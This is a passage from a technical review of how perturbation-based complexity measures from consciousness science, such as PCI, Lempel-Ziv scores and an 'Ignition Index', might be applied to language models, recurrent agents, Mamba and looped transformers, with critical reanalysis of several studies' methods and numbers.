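| One token | 0.091 | 10% |
| One seven-token cycle | 0.636 | 89% |
| One of the model's 24 layers, by simple division | 0.0038 | 0.4% |

Jones also measured the rate per cycle separately, by fitting a curve to the winning token's probability, read once per cycle. This gave an exponent of 0.647, within 2% of the value in the table. Lagzi found a rate of 0.02 per layer in a digit-recognition network, which therefore can't be called slower than 0.091 per token without a conversion between layers and tokens.

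No comparable evidence confirms the rate per layer. A difference grows unevenly through the layers, and some of its growth happens outside them. In a scan with a different steering vector, Jones separated the growth within the network from the growth that occurs when the network's final state is converted into probabilities and back into an embedding. The growth from this conversion was higher in chaotic settings than in nearly unsteered ones by 2.58 per token, on the scale of the exponent, while the growth within the network hardly differed.

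Other settings behaved like the seven-token case. Along one line of temperatures, 182 of 1,400 settings were chaotic, and in 65 of those the most probable text repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps. Someone who watched only the text would have reported no response to a small perturbation, even though the hidden difference nearly doubled with every cycle. In other chaotic settings, two copies that started a ten-billionth apart produced the same text for 10 to 151 steps while the gap between them grew. Jaca and colleagues suspected this kind of hidden growth in ordinary generation, but Jones stresses that the two systems are different.

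A negative exponent can also mislead, because it describes only what happens to very small perturbations. At one setting, the loop repeats "is it" from one starting state, and a blank line followed by "The existence" from another. The exponents are −1.19 and −0.13 per token, so small differences fade in either cycle. But a pulse strong enough to move the loop from one cycle to the other would change the text permanently. A magnetic pulse to the cortex may not be small enough for the exponent to describe its effect.

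### GPT-2 recorded once per token

Token-by-token recordings also suit measures designed for spontaneous brain activity. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) recorded GPT-2-medium, an older 24-layer model, as it wrote 256 tokens. They took 32 channels from each of layers 1, 4, 7 and 10 and treated each token as one time sample.

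Ugail and Howard's index, Ψ′, combines two properties. The first is how persistent a channel's fluctuations are over stretches of 4 to 32 tokens, and its score is highest when persistence is near a value typical of waking EEG. The second, metastability, is how much the synchrony between channels varies over time, based on fluctuations that take roughly 7 to 20 tokens. They standardized both over all 75 runs and averaged them, so a run with an index of zero is average for this experiment.

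| Condition (15 runs each) | What differed | Mean Ψ′ |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | Prompts that ask for proofs, plans or arguments | 0.411 |
| Repetition | Prompts that ask for one word or phrase over and over, at a lower temperature | −0.575 |
| Noisy | The complex prompts, at a much higher temperature | −0.194 |
| Pruned heads | The complex prompts, with 12 of 16 attention heads removed from blocks 20 to 23 | 0.167 |
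| Weight noise | The complex prompts, with random noise added to the weights of blocks 20 to 23 | 0.191 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, complex prompts scored significantly higher than noisy generation, but not than any other condition. The differences from the two damaged models could be due to chance. For the comparison with repetition, Ugail and Howard report a t value of 2.48, which wasn't significant after the correction. But their published means and standard errors imply a t value of about 7.9.

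None of the conditions involves a pulse. The damage lasts for all 256 tokens, like the weakened connections in the virtual cooling experiment of Kietzmann and colleagues. The runs are randomly sampled, with no matched unperturbed run to subtract. The index therefore describes ongoing activity under five conditions, not an evoked response.

The position of the recorded blocks matters even more, because activity moves only upwards within a forward pass. Damage to blocks 20 to 23 can therefore affect blocks 1 to 10 only by changing which tokens the model writes. If the undamaged model read the damaged model's text, its first ten blocks would produce exactly the same activations. The noisy condition also affects these blocks only through the text, since temperature changes only the choice of tokens, and the repetition condition differs only in its prompts and output. All the differences in the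 table are therefore effects of text on the same ten undamaged blocks.

Ugail and Howard themselves suggest this explanation for an odd result. When they used only blocks 1 and 4, the model with pruned heads scored 0.444 and the intact model 0.196. Pruning late layers can hardly improve the computation in early ones, but it can easily change the statistics of the generated text. A simple control would be to give all the texts to one intact model and compare the scores. If the recordings also included blocks 20 to 23, that comparison would isolate the effect of the damage on the network for a fixed text.

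### Correlations from the text and from the network

The persistence part of Ψ′ rests on correlations between activations at different tokens, and a text has such correlations before any network reads it. Words recur, and a paragraph about rockets stays about rockets. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, separate the two contributions by measuring correlations layer by layer:

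$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\big].$$

Here φ is the standardized activation at layer ℓ, and τ is the distance in tokens between the two positions. Before the first layer, activations are just embeddings, so c(τ) essentially measures a property of the text, namely how much more often than chance the same token appears at both positions.

Cagnetta and Acevedo found that correlations over long distances grow with depth in five models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3-8B, as the models read existing text from Wikipedia articles and other sources. Since every layer processes the same text, the growth must come from the network. To find its cause, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into many features, each active only some of the time. Features in deeper layers tended to stay active for more tokens in a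 row, although this levelled off or declined slightly in the last quarter of some models. When they shuffled the token positions, so that each feature was active as often as before but in random order, most of the growth in persistence disappeared.

An ablation supports a causal role for these features. Removing a single persistent feature reduced the correlation within its active stretch by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the text, while removing a feature that was active but not persistent changed the correlation by less than 1%.

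A second experiment used artificial texts with a known hierarchy, in which hidden variables govern pairs of tokens, groups of four, groups of eight and so on. Before training, the correlation in the layer examined was the same at every distance. During training, longer correlations appeared one level at a time, as the model learned the hidden variables at each level. So the texts contain structure that spans many tokens, but it appears in a network's activations only after the network learns to represent it.

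A layer with long correlations may not have a long evoked response. In a physical system at equilibrium, spontaneous fluctuations predict how the system will respond to a weak push. A transformer isn't such a system, and Cagnetta and Acevedo leave open whether layers with longer correlations also carry perturbations further. A feature for "rockets" may stay active for 100 tokens because every sentence mentions rockets and reactivates it, but if a pulse briefly activated the same feature during a text about cooking, the effect might be gone after one token. Testing whether the network sustains a change by itself requires perturbing it while the text stays fixed.

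### Tokens and the five properties of milliseconds

Tokens satisfy the first two properties better than layers do. At a fixed layer, the same weights produce each channel at every step, so each row of the response matrix keeps the same meaning. The update rule is also constant, as long as the state includes everything the rule uses, which is the whole text so far and its cached results.

That state can change a great deal during a run. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports that when GPT-2 gets stuck repeating a phrase, the repeated token's lead over its best competitor grows and then levels off. The same pulse might therefore break the loop early on but have no effect 200 tokens later, even though the weights are identical.

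The third property, return, holds only in part. Token feedback brings activity back to the lowest layer, but, as Farid points out, the full state can never return to an earlier one because the context only gets longer. When a model repeats a sentence, the recent tokens are the same but more text precedes them. Measures based only on the newest token will still show returns. Jaca and colleagues found regular stripes in plots of such returns when the model wrote numbered suggestions or reused a template, so the format of the text was enough to produce them.

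Each step is one token in every response, which formally satisfies the fourth property, but the amount of content per token varies. A perturbed run may use three more words to express the same thought, so every later token-by-token comparison matches different parts of the argument. The perturbed run may also stop earlier, so the two recordings can differ in length.

When time is counted in tokens, perturbing the model partway through a text gives a perfect baseline, because the runs are identical until the pulse. Perturbing the prompt gives no such baseline. The end of the response is harder to define, because with full attention, traces of the pulse stay in the cache, and after a token has changed, the distance between the runs levels off without returning to zero. The recording then ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches its length limit, so the apparent duration of the response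 depends on the length of the answer.

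## Recurrent steps as time: a perturbational complexity measure in small agents

A recurrent network carries a state of fixed size from step to step, so it can keep running after a pulse without adding to a text or a cache. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tried a PCI-style measurement on such networks. Phua built small agents modelled on theories of consciousness, injected a pulse of noise, and compressed the activity that followed into a score called PCI-A. More tightly connected agents scored lower, the opposite of what integrated information theory might lead one to expect. Phua stresses that none of the agents is conscious.

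### Four agents in an empty room

The agents move around a simple grid world in episodes of up to 32 steps. At each step, an agent sees a small patch of the grid and takes one of seven actions, such as turning or moving forward. A colour cue and an object-type cue appear briefly. The agent has to remember both while it moves, then report the colour at a first signal and the object type at a second.

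- The memoryless agent passes each observation through an image encoder and a feedforward network that picks an action. Nothing carries over to the next step.
- The recurrent agent adds a gated recurrent unit with 64 numbers in its state. Learned gates control how much of the old state survives each step.
- The workspace agent also has four slots of 16 numbers each. It computes a vector from its recurrent state and writes it into the first empty slot, or into slot 0 if all four are full. The part of the network that picks actions reads all the slots together. This design follows global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when a limited central store broadcasts it widely.
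- The self-model agent adds a module that reads the workspace, the recurrent state and the intended action, and estimates whether that action will be correct.

Phua trained the agents to imitate a hand-written program that solves the task, using 20 random seeds for each condition.

Phua let the cues enter only through the workspace to make it indispensable. The memoryless and recurrent agents have no workspace, so they never received the cues. They chose the right action on 16.1% and 15.2% of steps, respectively, about what guessing among seven actions would give. The workspace agent chose correctly on 90.7% of steps.

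### The PCI-A protocol

| Stage | What Phua specifies | What Phua leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | Noise added to the workspace | Its size and timing |
| Record | The workspace states that follow | The number of steps, though an episode has at most 32 |
| Binarization | The record becomes 0s and 1s | The threshold |
| Compression | A Lempel-Ziv algorithm of the kind used by gzip; the file size is the score | How a file size becomes a number between 0 and 1 |

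Phua also doesn't explain where the pulse is applied or which states are recorded in the two agents without a workspace. In a noise test, Phua added noise to the recurrent state of an agent without a workspace. The recurrent agent may therefore have received its pulse there too, but the memoryless agent has no state to perturb.

The original PCI keeps only activity that stands out from a baseline, and corrects for the amount of that activity. *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025) retains both steps in a simulation of the whole human brain. PCI-A, as described, has no baseline and no unperturbed run to subtract. It compresses all the activity after the pulse, including activity that would have occurred without it, so a high score need not mean that the pulse had any lasting effect.

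### The workspace agent scores lowest

| Agent | Raw PCI-A, mean ± standard deviation over 20 seeds |
|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Workspace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |

Phua gives no PCI-A value for the self-model agent. The gap between the recurrent and workspace agents is more than 20 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. The memoryless and recurrent agents are not clearly different, because the gap of 0.06 between them is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

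Phua offers three compatible explanations for the low workspace score. The main one is that a shared bottleneck makes activity redundant, because many units that follow a common signal behave alike, so their activity compresses well. The bottleneck may also pull the network back towards a few habitual states after a pulse. Finally, the baselines may score high because they fail at the task and behave erratically. This last explanation is plausible if Phua measured PCI-A with the cues routed as described above, since the test would then compare a competent agent with two that were guessing.

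The memoryless agent's score is the most informative of the three because, if the agent's observations stay the same, a pulse can affect its activity for only one step. Its score of 0.84 must therefore come from changing observations, the compression method, or both, and not from activity reverberating inside the network.

### What a slot does between writes

The inversion may also have a cause that doesn't involve the bottleneck. The workspace is meant to hold its contents until something overwrites them, whereas a recurrent state normally changes at every step. If Phua recorded workspace slots in one agent and a recurrent state in another, the two records contain different kinds of steps.

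The writing rule gives an estimate of how much this matters. One write fills one slot, so apart from the pulse itself, at most 16 of the 64 workspace values can change at a step. If every write consisted of random numbers, a quarter of each column in the binary record would be new and the rest would repeat the previous column. If the score is the compressed length divided by the original length, it would approach 0.25 for a long record. Short records compress less well, which would push the score up towards the published 0.33. Random writes have no redundancy between channels, so the low score in this calculation comes entirely from the writing rule.

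The estimate assumes a write at every step, as Phua's main description does, but a footnote refers to sparse writes that rarely fill the workspace. With two writes in 32 steps, only 32 of the 2,048 binary values would be new, or less than 2%. The published score would then have to come mostly from something else, such as the pulse or the overhead of the compressed file. Another of Phua's experiments confirms that slots hold their contents, because a cue's trace remained in the four-slot workspace through four distracting inputs and disappeared when the agent overwrote slot 0.

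*EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function* (Montoya, Cifre and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of persistence strongly affects compression. Lempel-Ziv complexity fell as successive samples became more alike, both in artificial sequences and in 1,632 single-trial EEG recordings from 51 people looking at pictures of faces. For a sequence of 0s and 1s that switches with probability q at each step, the normalized score of a very long record approaches the entropy from the PCI formula, with q in place of the fraction of 1s. A score of 0.78 then corresponds to a switching probability of 23%, and 0.33 to one of 6%. Independent channels that switch about every four steps in one agent and every sixteen in another could therefore produce the whole difference between the two scores. Short records score higher than the formula predicts, as Montoya and colleagues also found,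 so these probabilities are only illustrative.

The number of steps could also distort the scores. A record of 64 channels over 32 steps takes up 256 bytes when packed eight values to a byte. A standard gzip file adds 18 bytes, which is 7% of this record but 56% of a four-step one. Short records also leave little room for repetition. *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches* (2013) points out that when a sequence is short relative to its alphabet, its complexity is likely to be close to its length unless it is constant or periodic. A 256-byte record is short in this sense because a byte has 256 possible values. A recurrent state could therefore score near the maximum for any irregular activity, though unchanging slots would be an exception.

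None of this rules out Phua's explanation, but redundancy would require the recorded units to follow the broadcast. Phua describes a broadcast from the slots to the part that picks actions, and mentions no connection from the slots back to the recurrent state that writes to them. If there is none, the broadcast can influence later slot contents only through what the agent does and then sees.

### A rerun to separate the explanations

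The simplest test would be to attach four slots to the recurrent agent. They would fill by the same rule as the workspace, but no other part of the network would read them, so they would store information without acting as a bottleneck. If their record scores near 0.33, storage is enough to explain the result. If it scores near 0.78, the explanation has to involve how the workspace agent uses its slots.

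The experimenter should also record the workspace agent's recurrent state, which has 64 numbers, like the recurrent agent's. Similar scores in the two would suggest that the inversion is a property of the slots and not of the whole agent. For a fair comparison, all agents need the same number of recorded steps, threshold and pulse size relative to ordinary activity. The baselines would also need access to the cues, so that they don't fail throughout.

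Surrogate records would help measure redundancy between channels. *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity* compares the complexity of recordings with that of artificial surrogates. Here, each surrogate channel could switch as often as the original but independently of the other channels. If the real workspace record compressed much better than its surrogates, that would favour Phua's account.

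Phua subtracts the PCI-A of incorrect trials from that of correct trials to remove complexity caused by failure. But for the workspace agent, both values come from the same slots, so the difference doesn't show how those slots compare with a recurrent state.

### A response that continues outside the network

An agent's step combines an update of the network with an event in the world. Write s for the network's state, o for the observation, a for the action and e for the state of the room, including the agent's position. Then

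$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = E(e_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = O(e_{t+1}).$$

A pulse to s can affect the next step through the network's own state or through the room. The memoryless agent has only the second route. If a pulse makes it turn left instead of walking forward, it sees something different at the next step, so its activity differs.

A small example shows the effect on the response. An agent starts four cells from the end of a corridor, and its only unit receives the remaining distance as input. The agent moves forward whenever the unit is above 0, until it reaches the end. At step 0, a pulse sets the unit to 0, so the agent stays still for one step. The recurrent version adds half of the unit's previous value to its input. The table gives the absolute difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs.

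| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, free to act | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Memoryless, observations fixed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurrent, free to act | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Recurrent, observations fixed | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

With fixed observations, both runs receive what the unperturbed agent saw, and the memoryless agent's response lasts one step. When the agent is free to act, its position retains the effect of the perturbation, so the response lasts until the delayed agent reaches the end of the corridor. A longer corridor would prolong the response.

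The recurrent response also changes shape when the agent is free to act. It falls quickly, grows again and then fades, whereas with fixed observations it halves at every step. The second rise comes from the agent being one cell behind, but an experimenter who saw only this curve might conclude that activity had returned through the network, like a second wave in the cortex.

The workspace agent is probably very susceptible to this effect because small disturbances readily change its choices. In Phua's noise test, random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.04, or 4% of the slots' normal variation, reduced its accuracy at reporting the cues from 100% to 75%. The self-model agent remained above 80% accuracy with noise of 0.5. The same pulse could therefore change what the workspace agent does and sees next without changing what the self-model agent does and sees. A difference in their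 scores would then partly reflect their different views of the room.

### Replaying the same observations

Neuroscientists have studied this loop in animals and models. Buckley and Toyoizumi (2018), in *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity*, describe a simple brain whose activity fades with a time constant τ, the time it takes to fall to about 37%. If feedback through the environment has strength w and arrives without delay, the effective time constant becomes

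$$\tau_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\tau}{1-w\tau}.$$

In their example, τ is 1.05 and w is −0.5, which shortens the time constant to 0.69. Feedback of +0.5 would lengthen it to 2.21, and if wτ reaches 1, the response never fades. A network can therefore seem to damp or sustain a pulse by itself when feedback from its surroundings is partly responsible.

Buckley and Toyoizumi also reanalysed recordings from paralysed zebrafish larvae in a virtual stream. In one condition, signals from the fish's motor nerves controlled a moving pattern that it saw. In the other, the fish saw a replay of the same pattern. Slow fluctuations in neural activity were smaller on average when the fish had control (p = 0.046), and pairs of neurons were less correlated (p = 0.005). The visual input was identical, so it can't explain these differences.

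Simulated agents show similar effects. In *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling*, Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran (2016) compared a robot that could approach two kinds of light with a copy that received the same sensory signal but couldn't affect it. The free robot had metastable states (temporary patterns that a system enters and leaves) that the copy lacked. *The situated HKB model*, a study of a simple model of coupled oscillators, also finds that behaviour depends on whether the model interacts with its environment.

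Replay therefore changes the system under study, but a paired experiment can use it to isolate the network's own response. If both runs receive the unperturbed run's observations, any remaining difference has passed through the network's state. Forcing both runs to take the same actions also works if the room has no randomness, much as forcing the same tokens removes token feedback in a language model. However, the perturbed network may then output a left turn while receiving the view of an agent walking straight ahead, a combination that never occurred in training.

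With paired runs and fixed observations, the memoryless agent is a useful control because its response must end after one step. A protocol that gives it a high score is measuring something other than a lasting response. In the workspace agent, a pulse to one slot would stay there until a write replaced it, and would never reach another slot if the description of the connections is complete. In the recurrent agent, a pulse could spread through all 64 units. The ranking might therefore differ greatly from the published one, but only the memoryless agent's result is certain in advance.

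### Recurrent steps and the five properties of milliseconds

The recurrent agent has the first property, the same channels at every step. Each row of the response matrix follows one of 64 units throughout. Each slot also keeps its place in the workspace, although it may hold information about a colour at one step and an object at another.

The second property, a constant rule, also holds, because the weights don't change during an episode. The gates change from step to step, but they depend on the state and the observation, so they are part of the dynamics, as neuronal fatigue is in the cortex. They can greatly affect how long a response lasts. If a gate replaces half of a unit's old value at each step, the direct trace of a pulse halves in one step. If it replaces a tenth, halving takes about 6.6 steps. With observations held fixed, the two runs at least receive the same input while the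 trace decays.

The clearest advantage of recurrent steps over layers and tokens is that activity can return. A unit can excite others and receive activity back from them, and the whole state can come close to an earlier one because no growing context prevents it. This applies to the recurrent state but not necessarily to the slots, where a pulse may be able to return only through the room.

Each step is one update and one action, so a strong response can't lengthen it. But a step has no fixed length in milliseconds, and the designer decides how far an agent moves between updates. If the agent in the corridor updated its network twice per move, the same delay in the room would take twice as many steps, while the decay inside the network would take the same number as before.

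For the fifth property, the experimenter can record an unperturbed run as a baseline, but a 32-step episode may end before the response does. If the observations are fixed, the experimenter can repeat the last one for as long as necessary, while the same weights continue to update the same units, and check whether the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs disappears. Fixed observations also bring the recurrent agent closest to the brain's case, because a person has little time to act and see the result within 300 ms of a magnetic pulse.

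## State-space and looped models: two step counts in one network

In the recurrent agents of the previous section, each step is one update of the network. State-space and looped language models have a second step count besides tokens. In Mamba, a state-space model, each token moves the state forward by an amount that the model computes from its input. In Huginn-3.5B, a looped transformer, each token goes through the same few layers dozens of times. In both models, a response can fade over one count while it persists or grows over the other.

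### Tokens of unequal length

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the first design in *Mamba* (2023). Mamba has no attention, so it needs no growing cache. Each layer carries a state of fixed size from token to token. For a single number h in that state, the update is

$$h_t = e^{-r\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\,b_t\,x_t.$$

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, and b_t controls how much of it enters the state. The decay rate r is positive and fixed after training. Both b_t and the step size Δ_t depend on the input, as *TIDES* (2026) explains in a comparison of the Mamba models. According to *Mamba-3* (2026), the released code uses this rule, a simplification of the one in Gu and Dao's paper.

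The exponential comes from a differential equation in which h decays continuously and the step size Δ_t is the time between one token and the next. This time is internal to the model and unrelated to clock time. With r = 1, a step size of 0.1 leaves 90% of the old value after one token and 37% after ten, while a step size of 1 leaves 37% after one token. When the step size is close to 0, the state keeps nearly all of its old value and takes in almost nothing from the new token.

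Suppose a pulse adds δ_0 to h, and the perturbed and unperturbed runs then receive the same inputs. The input terms cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$\delta_t = e^{-r(\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_t)}\,\delta_0.$$

So the response depends on the model's internal time, which is the sum of the step sizes, and not on the number of tokens. The next table shows the same pulse passing through two texts, with r = 1.

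| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, step size | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text A, pulse remaining | 90% | 82% | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| Text B, step size | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text B, pulse remaining | 90% | 82% | 30% | 27% | 25% |

The responses to texts A and B follow the same curve when plotted against internal time, but five tokens cover 0.5 units of internal time in text A and 1.4 in text B. So the response to text B collapses at the third word when plotted by token, as if something had suppressed it.

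Very small step sizes act like oversampling in a brain recording, so a text that happens to produce them could lower the PCI even if the response goes through the same sequence of states.

Mamba has no single internal clock that could replace milliseconds. It computes separate step sizes for different channels and layers, so the same token may last 1 unit of internal time in one channel and 0.01 in another. Each column of a response matrix must refer to the same moment in every row, and only the token count allows this. The unit of internal time is also arbitrary, because doubling the decay rate r and halving every step size gives the same decay. An experimenter is probably better off recording by token and using each channel's step sizes to interpret its response.

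### Fading without spreading

As long as a Mamba layer's inputs stay the same, a pulse to its state only decays. Each number in the state decays independently, so the pulse can't spread from one number to another. It can't grow, because the decay factor is always below 1, and it can't vanish and return, because it keeps its sign.

The response is also proportional to the pulse. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that the update amounts to a linear system whose coefficients change from token to token (the linearity also lets hardware compute many steps in parallel). Doubling the pulse therefore doubles the response at every token, with no threshold. Any response that isn't proportional has to come from the connections between layers or, if the model is generating the text, from the text itself.

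Mamba-2 uses a single decay rate for each head (a group of channels) but handles time as Mamba does. *Mamba-3*, the current successor, also uses the previous token's input at each update. A pulse to one token's input can therefore enter the state twice, at that token and at the next, so the response may peak one token late.

Some other state-space models, including S5 and the one that *TIDES* introduces, have complex decay rates, which make a perturbation rotate between two coordinates as it shrinks. If it makes a quarter turn per token, the difference in the first coordinate is nonzero only at every other token. The activity does return to that coordinate, but it oscillates in place rather than traveling to another part of the network and back.

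### A pulse that changes its own clock

The formula for δ_t uses the same step sizes for both runs. This is correct for a single layer with fixed inputs, because the step sizes depend on the input and not on the state. But the layer's output is part of the next layer's input, so a pulse in one layer can lengthen or shorten the steps in the layers above it. If the pulse changes a generated token, it can change the steps in every layer.

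Suppose a number in an upper layer starts at 10 and decays at rate 1 without further input. Each step has size 0.1 except the first, which a pulse in the layer below lengthens to 0.2.

| | Start | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed run | 10 | 9.05 | 8.19 | 7.41 | 6.70 |
| Perturbed run | 10 | 8.19 | 7.41 | 6.70 | 6.07 |

The perturbed run passes through the same values as the unperturbed run, but one token earlier, so the two are identical and there is no response when they are compared at equal internal times. A token-by-token comparison instead shows a difference of 0.86 that appears at the first token and then fades slowly.

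With real text the two runs wouldn't match this neatly, because new input would keep arriving at different internal times. But the problem remains that the length of a step depends on the response, which it doesn't in a brain recording. To measure how much of a response comes from altered step sizes, an experimenter could force the perturbed run to use the step sizes of the unperturbed one. Any remaining difference between the runs would come from changed content.

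### Huginn's loop

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn-3.5B so that a model could do more computation on a hard problem without writing more tokens. It works like the small network that applies one layer four times, on a much larger scale. Two layers turn the text into a set of vectors, e. A block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two final layers convert the result into probabilities for the next token. If s_i is the state after i loops and R is the block,

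$$s_{i+1} = R(s_i, e), \qquad s_0 \text{ random}.$$

The number of loops varied during training and averaged 32. A token that gets 32 loops passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations, although the model has only eight distinct layers.

The state usually settles as the loops go on. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, found that the distance each loop moved the state, relative to the state's length, fell from 92% to about 2%. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, ran Huginn for 16 loops and counted a token as settled if the last third of its steps were on average less than a quarter as long as the first third. By this standard, at least 98% of tokens settled. Huginn's predictions took longer to become final than those of most other looped models they tested. Its most probable next token changed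 about one and a half times per token on average, and it took until loop 8 to 11 for 90% of the answer tokens to become final.

A fixed point is a state that the block no longer changes. Whether a pulse near it fades depends on the spectral radius, the factor by which repeated loops eventually stretch or shrink a small difference. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that if this factor is below 1 at the fixed point, the influence of the starting state decays exponentially.

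*Parcae* (2026) introduces a looped model in which part of the update multiplies the old state by learned factors. Training runs failed when the largest of these factors reached 1, so the design keeps them all below 1. A model that meets this condition may still amplify a pulse, because the transformer layers in the loop also respond to the old state. For example, if the multiplication keeps 0.9 of a difference in the state and the layers add another 0.2 of it, the difference grows by 10% per loop. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026), which studies a variant of this design, therefore measures the spectral radius of the whole update separately.

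### Loops, layers or tokens

Loops have most of the properties that make milliseconds a good time axis. The channels and the rule are the same on every loop. The input e also stays fixed while the model works on one token, as it does for an agent when the experimenter keeps repeating its last observation. The record can continue past the average number of loops used in training, since *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for up to 50 loops. However, the experimenter has to start both runs from the same random state, or the difference between them will include the difference between their starting states.

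Counting layers within the loop gives four times as many columns, but the rule then changes with each column and repeats every four columns. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) proves that when the block reaches a fixed point, every layer inside it also reaches one, and these points can differ. A converged state may therefore keep moving around a closed cycle of four positions. An experimenter would see this cycle as an endless oscillation when recording after every layer, but would see no movement when recording once per loop. Subtracting an unperturbed run removes the cycle if both runs have settled on it. Without an unperturbed run, as in the protocol Phua describes, an experimenter could mistake the cycle for a lasting response.

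Counting tokens hides changes between loops, because all the loops for one token make up a single step. In Huginn, the loop restarts from a random state at each token, so a pulse to the loop's state can reach the next token only through the key-value cache or a changed output. *LoopCoder-v2* says that standard caches store results for every layer on every loop. A pulse at loop 5 may vanish by loop 32 but leave altered results from loops 5 to 20 in the cache, where they can affect later tokens. So a response that has ended when measured in loops may start again at the next token.

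Designs differ in how they connect the two step counts. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) finds that near a fixed point, the end of the loop can stand in for the whole sequence of states, and tests a cache that shares results from the end of the loop. With such a cache, a pulse that fades before the loop ends should leave hardly any trace for later tokens. In contrast, *Looped World Models* (2026), on networks that predict how an environment changes, describes a design in which the final state of one time step can become the starting state of the next. The loops then form one long sequence, and a pulse can pass directly from each time step to the next.

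The number of loops per token may vary too. Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn can use different amounts of computation on different tokens without extra training. If the model's own computations determine when looping stops, a pulse may change the number of loops, much as it can change the step sizes in Mamba.

### The Ignition Index on two axes

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, compared two ways of counting Huginn's steps and got very different numbers. Ignition is the prediction of global workspace theory that the broadcast of information starts abruptly once a stimulus is strong enough. Rahbar looked for similarly abrupt changes inside 12 language models. At every layer, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) had to answer a question about the text, for example whether a sentence was grammatical. Rahbar also degraded the text by masking words, at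 six levels from intact to fully masked, and then fitted an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy A at layer ℓ:

$$A(\ell) = A_{\min} + \frac{A_{\max}-A_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}.$$

The index is the steepness β, averaged over tasks and levels of masking. The fitting procedure caps β at 300, and 23% of the fits reached this cap.

| | Mean index | Mean without fits at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
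| Feedforward transformers (9 models) | 130.0 | 77.2 |
| Huginn along depth | 111.0 | 56.8 |
| Huginn along loops | 234.8 | Not reported |
| Mamba (2 models) | 68.7 | 36.4 |

Rahbar predicted that Huginn would score highest. When it scored below the feedforward models, Rahbar repeated the analysis along the loops and concluded that recurrence sharpens the transition if measured along the right axis. The idea is reasonable, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

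The first reason is that the fits cap steepness at 300. On the task where the two axes differ most, Huginn's steepness was 44.9 along depth and 299.9 along loops, so the higher value reflects the cap rather than a measured steepness. Many of the other loop fits must also have been close to the cap. If the loop fits below it averaged 56.8, the same as the depth fits, nearly three quarters of the loop fits would have to be at 300 to give a mean of 234.8.

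Measurements taken once per loop also can't resolve curves this steep, though the probe's accuracy may well have jumped from one loop to the next. The rise from 10% to 90% of the accuracy range takes about 4.39/β steps, so an index of 234.8 corresponds to a fiftieth of a loop. Rahbar's plots rescale depth to run from 0 to 1, and if the fits do too, the rise takes about 0.6 of a loop in a run of 32. Either way, the rise falls between two neighbouring measurements.

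The two axes also largely overlap. Rahbar explains in an appendix that the depth curve for Huginn treats each loop as a "pseudo-layer" and adds the layers before and after the block. With 32 loops, the depth curve has 36 points, so the comparison is largely between the loops and the same loops with four points added. If the depth axis had counted every layer inside the block, the units would need converting. Each loop has four layers, so a steepness of 234.8 per loop is only 58.7 per layer, which is below 111.0 and would reverse the ranking.

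The gap between transformers and Mamba is better supported, since it remains when the fits at the ceiling are left out. But the Mamba group mean of 68.7 is lower than the values Rahbar reports for the two Mamba models, 78.9 and 111.5. Rahbar says the group mean comes from all the individual fits, but if the model values used the same fits, the mean would have to lie between them. The smaller Mamba model also scores about the same as Huginn does along depth.

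Rahbar ran a useful control that trained the probes on randomly shuffled labels. The mean index fell from 113.1 to 11.8, which suggests that the steep curves depend on real information about the text. Huginn was missing from this control because its job ran out of computing time, so the control doesn't test the comparison between Huginn's two axes.

Even a precise index would not measure an evoked response. A probe shows what a classifier can read from the activations, and masking changes the input for the whole run, so there is no brief pulse to follow from step to step. In the human experiments that inspired the index, steepness describes how the brain's response grows with stimulus strength, while Rahbar's curve describes how accuracy grows with depth at a fixed strength. Rahbar acknowledges that the results concern "structural ignition analogs, not temporal ignition".

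### Pulses inside the loop

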